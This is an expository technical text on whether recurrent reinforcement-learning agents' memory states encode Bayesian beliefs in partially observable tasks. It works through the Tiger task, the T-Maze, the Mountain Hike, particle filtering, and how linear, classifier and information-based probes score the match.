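# Probing recurrent reinforcement-learning agents for beliefs in partially observable tasks

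## Memory and belief in partially observable tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting it so that its later actions earn more reward from the environment. The simplest theory assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment at every step, but few practical tasks allow this. For example, a robot in an office building may see a stretch of corridor that looks like several others, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Such tasks are usually modeled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). An agent in a POMDP can act optimally based on a belief, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done.

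Most modern agents use a recurrent neural network instead of explicitly computing a belief. The network's memory is a vector of numbers that training shapes, and researchers need experiments to find out whether that vector encodes something like a belief. They run these experiments mainly on small tasks, where they can compute the correct belief themselves.

### The interaction loop

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) by six components: a set of environment states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. The observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observation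 o when action a has led to s′. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent then receives an observation of that state but not the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the history. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more. The expected return equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every history.

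A policy that responds only to the latest observation would make the office robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Keeping the entire history avoids this problem, but the history grows with every step, so the agent needs a summary. One candidate is the single most likely state, but that leaves out how sure the agent is. A robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might be on the seventh may do best to look for a landmark before going anywhere. The belief keeps this uncertainty by giving each state s a probability b(s), conditional on the history.

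### Updating a belief

The agent does not have to reread the history to get its belief. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b, the action a and the new observation o into the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each next state s′ after the action, based on the old belief and before the agent observes o. The factor O(o | s′, a) then puts more weight on states that make o likely and less on the others. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

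Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent can recognise, and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each ordinary cell. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells is (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another move east, again without seeing the goal, it is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). Although the agent has made the same observation each time, it now has good reason to think it is at the east end, because from the second cell it would probably have reached the goal.

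The same paper contains the Tiger task, which later researchers also use to examine trained networks. There are two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives +10 for opening the reward's door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives −1 and produces a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the task resets and the tiger goes behind either door with equal probability.

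Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation changes the belief, and a growl from the left gives

b′ = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the number of growls from each side, not on their order or total number.

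Opening the right-hand door pays 10 with probability b and −100 with probability 1 − b, an expected payoff of 110b − 100.

| Lead of left growls over right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Listening always gives a reward of −1. With one decision left, opening has a higher expected reward than listening when 110b − 100 > −1, or b > 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues give the same threshold, with 0.1 as the corresponding limit for the other door. At a belief of 0.85, the agent should listen again however many steps remain, because opening has an expected reward of −6.5 and resets the belief to 0.5, while listening has a reward of −1 and leaves the belief at 0.97 or, at worst, 0.5.

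When the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, whether it should open a door depends on how many steps remain. With exactly two steps left, opening now and listening afterwards is worth 6.7 − 1 = 5.7. Listening first gives a reward of −1, but with probability 0.83 the agent hears a third growl from the left and can then open a door worth 9.4, which brings the total to about 6.6. The best two-step policy therefore never opens a door on its first step. Over a long horizon with discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side has growled two more times than the other, then open the opposite door. If growls are correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. The optimal agent still listens at a lead of four, even though its belief is then 0.92, above the 0.9 threshold for opening a door when only one step remains.

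The most likely state is "tiger on the left" whether its probability is 0.85 or 0.97, so an agent that stored only that state could not tell when to stop listening.

### The belief is enough, which does not make it necessary

Different histories can produce the same belief. The history left, left, right, left gives a belief of 0.97, and so does left, left. Such histories give identical probabilities for all future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) sets out the general case. By the Markov property, the future depends on the past only through the present state, and the belief contains everything the history reveals about that state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

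Optimal values therefore depend on the history only through the belief. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) write the best expected return after a history and an action as a function of the belief and that action. A planner can therefore treat the POMDP as a fully observed decision problem in which the "states" are beliefs and the reward for an action is its average reward under the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent may seem to earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good. They answer that the update uses a correct model of the task, so the belief matches the true probabilities and the average reward under the belief is what the agent actually gets on average. This is not guaranteed if the agent has the wrong figure for the growl's reliability.

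These results show that an agent *can* act optimally on the belief, but not that it must hold one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same point about the classical results, then tries to prove a converse. It argues that an agent must distinguish between histories that affect the outcomes of actions differently if it does nearly as well as possible, on average, across a set of tasks about predicting those outcomes. An agent that has mastered a single game need not meet this condition.

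An agent can play the Tiger task optimally without storing probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues convert the optimal policy into a plan graph, a small machine that moves from node to node as growls arrive and takes the action written on each node. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the machine only needs to track how many more growls have come from one side than the other, from −2 to +2. In this task, each value of that difference corresponds to exactly one belief, so the belief can still be recovered from it. In general, though, one node covers a whole region of beliefs that call for the same plan, so an agent's memory can merge those beliefs without reducing its return.

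A memory can also drop parts of the belief. Suppose the room with the two doors has a clock that the agent glimpses now and then and that never affects a payoff. The full belief includes a distribution over the time of day, which an optimal agent does not need. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that optimal control may need the belief about only some state variables.

### A recurrent network has an update of the same form

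Exact beliefs are hard to compute outside small tasks. The update needs the functions T and O, which an agent learning from experience does not have, and the sum over states becomes intractable when the state space is very large or continuous. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the amount of computation as the reason deep reinforcement learning summarises the history in a learned vector instead.

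In a recurrent network that vector is the memory state, which the network carries from one time step to the next. (The literature usually calls it the "hidden state", an unlucky name in a field where the environment's state is hidden too.) Writing hₜ for the memory state and bₜ for the belief at step t, the two updates are

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The functions f and u both take the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. The task fixes f, which is Bayes' rule with the right T and O, while training sets the weights of u.

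Lambrechts and colleagues train a network to estimate the best expected return for each action from hₜ alone, so any past information that bears on future reward can affect the estimates only through hₜ. The belief would be a suitable value for hₜ, and f a suitable choice of u. But the training signal doesn't include the belief. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's estimate and the reward that followed plus the network's next estimate. An agent whose network learns only from this kind of signal is a reward-only agent. Lambrechts and colleagues take the similarity between the two updates as a reason to look inside the network, and it justifies little more than that. Even if hₜ contains the belief, no coordinate is labelled "tiger on the left", and the information may be distorted and spread across many coordinates.

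### Beliefs about observations

A belief over environment states refers to things the agent never observes. An alternative is the predictive belief, the probability distribution over future observations given the history and a choice of future actions.

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) built a theory on this idea. Its basic unit is the test, a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "listen, growl from the left, listen, growl from the left". The probability of a test is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test. Littman and colleagues prove that any environment with a finite POMDP model has a predictive state representation that uses only linear formulas for this calculation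 and needs no more tests than the smallest such model has states.

In the Tiger task, one test is enough to recover the belief b that the tiger is on the left. The probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b), or 0.15 + 0.7b. Each belief therefore gives a different prediction, and a predicted probability of 0.745 corresponds to a belief of 0.85.

For larger tasks, the probabilities of the tests form a matrix U with one row per environment state and one column per test. The vector of predictions is the belief multiplied by U. If the rank of U equals the number of states, the multiplication can be undone, so the predictive belief determines the belief. If the rank is lower, some different beliefs give the same predictions for every possible future.

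How accurately predicted observations determine the belief is also a matter of degree. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022), which concerns tasks with several agents, requires the smallest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities to stay above a fixed positive number. For listening in the Tiger task, that value is 0.7, but it falls to 0.3 if the growl is right 65% of the time. An error of 0.03 in the predicted growl then becomes an error of 0.1 in the belief, compared with 0.04 in the original task.

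The predictions also have to reach more than one step ahead. Littman and colleagues describe a line of five states with two actions. "Float" moves the system one place left or right at random, but a move past either end leaves it in place. "Reset" sends it to the right-hand end, and the agent observes a 1 only if the system was already there. The chance of seeing a 1 on a reset is 0.5 after either one or two floats since the last reset, so one-step predictions are the same for both histories. If the agent floats once more before resetting, the chance is 0.5 for the first history and 0.375 for the second. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) reviews the general result that, in a POMDP, correct one-step predictions of observations and rewards do not guarantee correct predictions over several steps.

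Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, give an example in which predicting observations perfectly is not enough to choose the right action. An agent walks up and down a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and another for dropping the load at the other end. It observes whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten states (five positions, loaded or not), and U has rank five. An agent that reaches the middle cell from the loading end is carrying a load, and one that reaches it from the unloading end is not, so an agent's history shows whether it is loaded. But the same actions would give both agents the same future observations, so their predictive beliefs are identical, although they should walk in opposite directions.

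Baisero and Amato then planned with the closest reward function that the predictions could express. The resulting policy goes to one end and stays there. Its average return was 0.6, against 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random moves. In 8 of the 63 small tasks they checked, linear formulas on the predictions could not reproduce the rewards. This is common enough to matter to anyone who adds a predictive loss (a training objective for forecasting observations) in the hope that an agent will learn a belief. The Tiger task does not have this problem, because its predictions completely determine the belief.

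### Probes

To find out what a memory state contains, researchers fit a probe, a separate model that takes the memory state as input and tries to predict the belief or the true environment state. The probe must not change the agent. For instance, in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to read an agent's position and orientation out of a recurrent network, and let no gradient (the signal that adjusts weights) flow from the classifier back into that network. The experimenter can read the true state from the simulator and compute the reference belief from the known T and O, using the Bayes update above. Decodability is how well the probe does on data it was not fitted to.

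Such a study tests whether a probe can decode the full belief, including its uncertainty, from a trained agent's memory state, or only the part that matters for reward, or only something like the most likely state. It also tests whether agents whose memory matches the belief more closely earn higher returns.

The theory does not settle whether good performance and a decodable belief go together. A network could play the Tiger task perfectly using a coarse summary from which a probe recovers little. It could also hold an accurate belief of 0.97 in memory but have an output layer that uses it poorly, so the belief would be decodable and the return low. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) train recurrent agents on the Tiger task, among others, and object that decoding "only measures correlations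 between representations". A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but showing whether the agent's choices depend on it takes a different kind of test.

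## Choosing a task and computing the belief to look for

To compare a memory state with a belief, the experimenter must first compute the belief, and how accurately they can do so depends on the task. In a task with a few hundred environment states and known transition and observation functions, Bayes' rule gives the belief exactly. If the state is continuous but the functions are known, a particle filter gives an approximation. In a 3D simulator that sends the agent rendered images, the experimenter can usually only log the true state while the agent plays.

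### The T-Maze

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) introduced the T-Maze to test how long a recurrent network could retain information. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. The corridor cells in between all look the same. At the junction, the correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn −0.1, and either one ends the episode. Standing still also gives −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor length from 5 to 70 and pointed out that the agent has to remember "just one bit of information".

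Lambrechts and colleagues use this maze with a discount factor of 0.98. A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions, counting the start and the junction, and there are two layouts (treasure up or treasure down), so there are 102 non-terminal states. The belief is a list of 102 probabilities, one for each of these states, and computing the exact Bayes update takes negligible time.

If every move succeeds, the belief update is trivial because the sign reveals the layout, the agent knows it starts in the first cell, and each action has one possible result. For example, after the "up" sign and three moves to the right, the belief puts probability 1 on "up layout, cell 3".

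An agent that plays optimally spends one step in each of the 51 positions, and each layout comes up half the time, so all 102 states are equally frequent. Identifying the agent's state takes log₂(102) = 6.67 bits, with log₂(51) = 5.67 for the position and 1 for the layout. The mutual information between the memory state and the belief (the number of bits you learn about one from the other) can't exceed 6.67 bits in this task.

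Now suppose that the memory holds only part of this. A memory with the position and no layout shares 5.67 bits with the belief, but the agent has to guess at the junction. A memory with the layout and the current observation distinguishes only the start, the corridor and the junction. The agent is in the corridor for 49 of its 51 steps, so the observation adds just

(49/51) · log₂(51/49) + 2 · (1/51) · log₂(51) = 0.28 bits

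to the one bit for the layout. But it is all the agent needs to go right until it sees the junction and then turn the correct way. The reward for turning comes after 50 moves, so the optimal return is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ = 1.46. An agent that guesses gets an average of 1.95 at the junction instead of 4, for a return of 0.71.

| What the memory holds | Bits shared with the belief | Correct turns | Expected return |
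|---|---|---|---|
| Position and layout | 6.67 | always | 1.46 |
| Position only | 5.67 | half the time | 0.71 |
| Layout and current observation | 1.28 | always | 1.46 |

If an experimenter graded the memories by the number of bits, the second would score 85% and the third 19%, even though the third agent plays perfectly.

### What a policy needs and what a value function needs

A policy only has to pick the right action, but a value function has to give the expected return of each action, which in the T-Maze depends on the distance to the junction. From position p the best return is 4 × 0.98^(50 − p), which is 1.46 at the start, 2.41 halfway and 4 at the junction. A memory that holds only the layout and the current observation gives the same estimate in all 49 corridor cells. The best single estimate is the average, 2.51, while the true values run from 1.49 to 3.92. An exact value function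 therefore needs the position as well as the layout, which is used at the junction. Together these make up the whole state, which takes 6.67 bits. An approximate value function can merge neighbouring cells in pairs, which saves about one bit and causes errors of about 1%, because their values differ by 2%.

The agents of Lambrechts and colleagues learn a value function, which trains them to remember their position whether or not their choice of action depends on it. The high mutual information of the best agents, about 6.5 bits, is therefore less surprising than it would be in an agent that learned only a policy. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for agents that learn a policy directly, because the value function of a policy approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. That is a good argument about a critic, the part of such an agent that estimates returns, but it doesn't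 cover an actor, the part that chooses actions, if the actor has its own memory. Such an actor could play the T-Maze perfectly with the 1.28 bits in the table.

How far back an agent must remember is separate from how much it must remember. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define memory length as the smallest number of recent steps that gives the same result as the full history. They prove that an optimal policy with the shortest possible memory length has a memory length no greater than that of its value function, which is at most the larger of the lengths for predicting rewards and observations. In the Repeat First task, they estimate a policy memory length of 2, whereas predicting rewards and observations takes the whole episode. In the T-Maze, both lengths equal the full episode because the policy needs the sign from the first step, so memory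 length alone does not reveal the gap of more than five bits.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures, in bits, how much a recurrent policy must carry in memory to reproduce a given expert's actions. In the paper's example, a robot sees two independent binary cues, which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. While it waits, its action doesn't depend on either cue, but it has to carry 2 bits. It has to carry 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. Similarly, the agent in the T-Maze corridor goes right in both layouts but still has to remember the sign.

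Some experimental evidence also suggests that a value function needs more. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that a memory good enough to estimate values must allow a decoder to recover how actions change the nearby environment. The test uses a fork where the same action can lead to different places in different versions of the task. For one recurrent agent, a decoder given the agent's memory and the action mispredicted the next state 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most frequent next state. For a memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than this baseline. The evidence comes only from the fork, because the corridors work the same way in every version.

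### The Mountain Hike and the particle filter

In Lambrechts and colleagues' version of the Mountain Hike, the agent walks on a square map with coordinates from −1 to 1. It starts at (−0.8, −0.8), and the episode ends when it comes within 0.1 of the top at (0.8, 0.8). Each action moves it 0.1 in one of four directions, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its only observation is its altitude relative to the top, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The reward is also this altitude, which is negative, so the agent does best by getting to the top quickly while keeping to the ridges. Many places have the same altitude, so the agent has to work out where it is from the sequence of readings and its own moves. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing one of four directions at random. It never observes this direction, and its actions are relative to it.

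Several tasks share this name. In the earlier version of *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018), the agent gets a noisy reading of its position. *Informed POMDP* (2023) uses four versions, with position or altitude as the observation and a fixed or random orientation. A position reading narrows the belief to one blurred spot on the map, while an altitude reading alone leaves it spread along a whole contour line.

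A continuous map has infinitely many possible states, so the belief can't be written as a list with a probability for each. A particle filter instead represents the belief with a large number of sample states, or particles, each with a weight. It requires a way to draw starting states, draw a next state given a state and an action, and calculate how probable an observation is in a given state.

1. Draw M particles from the distribution of starting states.
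2. Give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the first observation in that state, then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. When the agent acts, draw M particles from the weighted set, with replacement. Heavy particles tend to come up several times and light ones drop out.
4. Move each particle by drawing a next state for the action that the agent took.
5. Weight each particle by the probability of the new observation, normalise, and go back to step 3 for the next action.

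The fourth step does the work of the sum in the Bayes update, and the fifth does the work of the observation factor.

Suppose four particles have altitudes of −0.30, −0.50, −0.55 and −0.90, and the agent's altimeter reads −0.50. With noise of 0.1, their weights are 0.07, 0.50, 0.44 and almost 0, so two particles have most of the weight. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in the nimble R Package* (2017) gives the standard measure of this concentration, the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 if all four particles have equal weight and 1 if one particle has all the weight. Here it is 2.3. With noise of 0.01, the second particle would have practically all the weight, and the effective sample size would be 1.0. More accurate sensors therefore make the filter harder to run, a problem that *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized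 particle filter* (2017) describes for small observation noise in general. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) adds that states with many dimensions have the same effect.

Resampling (step 3) removes useless particles but fills the set with copies. In epidemic modeling, *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) recommends resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a chosen fraction of the number of particles. The filter of Lambrechts and colleagues resamples at every step. This is probably harmless for positions, because the movement noise spreads the copies out again. But the orientation in the Varying Mountain Hike never changes during an episode. If all the particles with the true orientation drop out early, no later step can bring it back, and the filter will go on to produce a confident but wrong belief. An experimenter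 can check for this by running the filter several times on the same history with different random draws. Another useful check is to run it on a small discrete task, such as a T-Maze with unreliable moves, where the exact belief is available for comparison.

The reference belief should stay a set of weighted particles rather than be reduced to a mean and a covariance. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, warn that a belief with one peak and a symmetric belief with several can have similar means and covariances but require different actions. In the first step of the Varying Mountain Hike, for example, the agent goes "forward" without knowing which way it faces, so it ends up about 0.1 from the start in one of four directions. The average of those four positions is the starting point, where the agent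 most likely isn't.

Some continuous tasks can be handled without particles. Kuo and colleagues use a cart on a track, where position and speed are continuous but the goal is at either +1 or −1. The agent has to infer the goal from a noisy reward. Because the goal is the only unknown and has two possible values, the belief is a single probability and the Bayes update is exact.

### Simulators that only log the true state

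With camera images, the particle filter fails at its fifth step because the experimenter can run the simulator forward from any state but has no useful formula for the probability of an image given the state. If the rendering is deterministic, any state whose view differs by one pixel gives the image a probability of zero, so the filter discards nearly all its particles at once.

Studies of such environments score the probe against the true state instead. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) decodes the agent's position, its orientation and a top-down map of its surroundings from its memory, without affecting its training. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), a linear classifier assigns a probability to each location in a 3D maze, with 50 in the small mazes and 135 in the large ones. Its predictions become uncertain when the agent respawns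 at a new place, and more certain as the agent sees more of the maze.

This resembles a belief, but an experimenter needs a reference belief to tell whether the uncertainty is the right size. After one growl in the Tiger task, even a perfect memory only allows a probe to name the right door 85% of the time. In the deterministic T-Maze a perfect memory allows 100%, so a score of 85% would mean that the memory has lost something. A probe with no access to memory provides a baseline for the lower end of the scale. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports that, after an initial phase of exploration, a probe on a trained model's memory predicts 94% of a maze's wall layout correctly, against 84.1% for a baseline without memory, so the memory accounts for about ten points.

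### Tasks where the belief is always certain

The deterministic T-Maze is a flawed test of beliefs because the agent is never uncertain. The reference belief always puts probability 1 on the true state, so a probe that decodes the belief is only decoding the state. A network could pass by counting its steps and storing the sign, without representing anything like a probability.

Adding noise to the observations doesn't necessarily help. Bakker also ran a version in which two of the three numbers the agent sees in the corridor are random. This makes learning harder, but the agent's moves always succeed, so its history still determines the state exactly.

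The same problem affects many larger tasks. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) studies POMDPs in which the last m steps of the history always identify the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) considers this condition plausible for video games, citing successful agents that see only the four most recent observations. The condition does not hold for every task. In that paper's three simulated locomotion tasks, the error in predicting the state persisted, especially early in an episode.

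Lambrechts and colleagues also use a stochastic T-Maze, in which a random direction replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.3. When the agent tries to go right, it advances with probability 0.775, stays where it is with probability 0.15 and moves back with probability 0.075. If it goes right three times and sees "corridor" each time, it must be in cell 1 after the first move, because the start cell would show the sign. After the second move, it is in cell 2 with probability 0.84 and cell 1 with probability 0.16. After the third, the probabilities are 0.66 for cell 3, 0.25 for cell 2 and 0.09 for cell 1. These probabilities are the belief a probe would look for.

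In the stochastic maze, the agent is uncertain only about its position, and the best policy is still to go right until the junction appears. The agent does need to know the layout, but that is certain from the first step. The stochastic maze is therefore a good task for finding uncertainty in a network that estimates values, but a poor one if the network only chooses actions.

Tasks where the agent's choice depends on how uncertain it is give a cleaner test. The Varying Mountain Hike qualifies, because the direction in which the agent should walk depends on an orientation that it has to infer. Kuo and colleagues chose several small tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution:

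- In a two-armed bandit, the agent chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. It becomes more certain with each pull, but a finite number of pulls never settles the matter.
- In a dynamic version, each lever switches between two payout rates at random, so old evidence loses its value.
- The dynamic Tiger task lets the tiger move from one door to the other. The agent then has to weigh listening for longer against the risk that what it has heard is out of date.

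They also include an "oracle" bandit with eleven levers. One of the first ten pays 5 and the others pay 1, while the payout of the eleventh reveals which lever pays 5. The agent starts with log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty, and one pull of the eleventh lever removes all of it. The task tests whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information, more than whether its memory can represent degrees of confidence.

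A simple precaution is to calculate the average entropy of the reference belief over the histories used for probing. If it is close to zero, probing on this task can't show whether the agent's memory holds beliefs or only states.

### Which variables, and whose histories

The experimenter also has to decide which parts of the state the belief should cover. Lambrechts and colleagues extend their tasks with variables that wander at random and don't affect the rewards, and they give the agent noisy readings of these too. Each random step and the noise in each reading have a variance of 1. The exact belief about such a variable is a normal distribution, so it can be computed without particles, and its variance settles at 0.62. With four of these variables, the agent's memory had more mutual information with the belief about them than with the belief about the maze, because there is so much to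 know about those variables. A single score for the entire state would mostly have measured how well the network tracked the irrelevant variables, so they scored the two parts separately.

In an extreme case, Li and colleagues give a robot arm an object with one of up to 512 possible masses. The mass affects how the arm moves but never what the expert does, so including it in the reference belief would add up to 9 bits that a perfect imitator can ignore. Including variables that the agent can see directly would instead overstate its memory, because a probe can read them from the latest observation. Gupta and colleagues split the state into an observed and an unobserved part and compute a belief only for the unobserved part, which is a sensible rule for probing too.

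A similar split appears in benchmarks. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) pairs a T-Maze of length 10 with a "fully observable" version, in which the agent sees the layout at every step but not its position. The difference in return between the two versions measures the value of remembering the sign, which is the only thing the policy has to remember.

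Finally, the policy used to generate the histories limits the score. An untrained agent in the T-Maze might keep walking into the wall at the start. It would then visit only two states, one for each layout, so the mutual information between its memory and the belief couldn't exceed 1 bit, however good the memory was. Once the agent learns to walk down the corridor, the limit rises to 6.67 bits. Part of any increase in the score during training may therefore come from the agent visiting more states.

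Lambrechts and colleagues measure mutual information under the agent's current policy, so this objection applies to their main results. But they repeated the measurement for one common type of recurrent network, the GRU, on histories from policies that act at random some or all of the time. The mutual information still rose under the fully random policy, which stays the same throughout training, so that rise can't come from a change in where the agent goes.

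In the Tiger task, neither an optimal agent nor a random one produces histories with a wide range of beliefs. The optimal agent's histories contain only five different beliefs, so a probe could pass by recognising five clusters. The random agent opens doors so often that it rarely hears even two growls in a row. To get a wider range, the experimenter has to make the agent listen for a set number of steps, then run the trained network on those histories.

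## Reading the belief out of memory and scoring the match

To probe a trained agent, the experimenter runs it on a set of episodes and records the memory state h and the reference belief b at every step. The two vectors usually have different lengths, so they can't be compared by subtracting one from the other. Researchers have used four measures instead: a linear regression, a classifier for the true state, an estimate of mutual information, and a pair of maps between memory and belief. These measures can give very different results for the same network.

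### Linear regression

The simplest probe predicts each entry of the belief as a weighted sum of the memory coordinates plus a constant. The experimenter picks the weights that minimise the squared error on one set of episodes, then scores the predictions b̂ on another set:

R² = 1 − Var(b − b̂) / Var(b)

Here Var is the sum of the variances of the belief's entries. A score of 1 means the predictions match the belief perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than always predicting the average belief.

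*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applies this score to a model of animal conditioning. In each trial, a reward follows an odour after 6 to 14 steps. In a second version, 10% of trials omit the reward. A GRU with 50 units learns to estimate future reward, and its actions have no effect on the task. The environment has 25 states, which record how long the current wait has lasted. The mean R² over 12 networks was 0.61 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

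Only the second version tests uncertainty. In the first, the odour and the reward reveal the state exactly, so the belief always puts probability 1 on a single state. In the second, the probability that the current trial has no reward starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.21 after ten steps without a reward.

An R² of 0.67 leaves a third of the variance unexplained. The network may have lost the information, or may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover it from. The deterministic T-Maze shows how much the form matters. Suppose the corridor has length 50 and the memory has 52 coordinates. The first 51 encode the position, with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, and the last encodes the layout, with 1 for "up" and −1 for "down". This memory determines the belief completely. But the belief's entry for "up layout, cell 3" should be 1 only when the position is cell 3 *and* the layout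 is up, and a weighted sum can't compute "and". When the agent is in cell 3, the sum's best prediction for this entry is about one half, whichever the layout.

If all 102 states are equally frequent, this memory gets an R² of 0.505, or 0.495 without the layout coordinate. The one bit that determines which way the agent should turn therefore adds 0.01 to R². A memory with a separate coordinate for each of the 102 states would score 1, although it contains the same information as the one that scores 0.505.

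### A counter for the Tiger task

The problem is milder in the Tiger task. Suppose the memory is a single number m, the number of right growls minus the number of left growls, and the experimenter probes it on histories where m takes each value from −2 to 2 equally often. The value of m determines the belief exactly. The best linear fit to the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5 − 0.258m.

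| Right growls minus left growls | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Best straight line | Log-odds of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.970 | 1.016 | 3.47 |
| −1 | 0.850 | 0.758 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.242 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.030 | −0.016 | −3.47 |

The line has an R² of only 0.97, even though the memory is perfect. It gives a probability below 0 at one end and above 1 at the other, and it is off by 0.09 at a lead of one. The log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), change by 1.73 with every growl, so they are exactly linear in m. A linear probe for them therefore gets an R² of 1.

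In addition to the loss of 0.03, the score can rank a worse representation above a better one. Suppose the experimenter probes a later layer that holds only which side leads, encoded as −1, 0 or 1. A layer that reads the full count can compute this summary, but a recurrent memory that held only the summary could not update it, because a left growl after a right lead may or may not produce a tie. The layer has the same value for a lead of one, where the agent should listen, and a lead of two, where it should open a door. Yet the best linear fit from this layer to the belief, which gives 0.91 for either lead, has an R² of 0.98, higher than the count's.

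With log-odds as the target, the count scores 1 and the side-only layer 0.90, which is the right order. But log-odds are infinite whenever the belief assigns probability 0 or 1 to a state, as it does at every step of the deterministic T-Maze. An experimenter can cap them, but then the extreme beliefs dominate the variance and the score depends on the cap.

### Predicting the true state

Instead of the belief, a probe can try to predict the state that the environment was actually in. Hennig and colleagues fit a multinomial logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the memory coordinates for each state and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total). If πₜ(s) is the probability that the probe gives to state s at step t, and sₜ is the true state, the score is the average log-likelihood on held-out data:

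ℓ = (1/T) Σₜ ln πₜ(sₜ)

The log loss is −ℓ. The probe never receives the belief, but the belief is the best possible answer. Given a history, the true state is s with probability b(s). If the probe answers with a distribution q, its expected log loss is −Σₛ b(s) ln q(s). Answering b itself would give −Σₛ b(s) ln b(s), the entropy of the belief. The difference between the two is

KL(b‖q) = Σₛ b(s) ln(b(s)/q(s)),

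the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to b. This is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, we have

−KL(b‖q) = Σₛ b(s) ln(q(s)/b(s)) ≤ Σₛ b(s) (q(s)/b(s) − 1) ≤ 0,

with equality only if q = b. The expected log loss is therefore lowest when the probe gives the exact belief.

For example, after one left growl in the Tiger task, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. A probe that outputs 0.85 has an expected log loss of 0.42, compared with 0.55 for an output of 0.97 and 0.69 for an output of 0.5. Outputs of 0.85 and 0.97 both predict the left door, so they have the same accuracy, but the overconfident one has a higher log loss.

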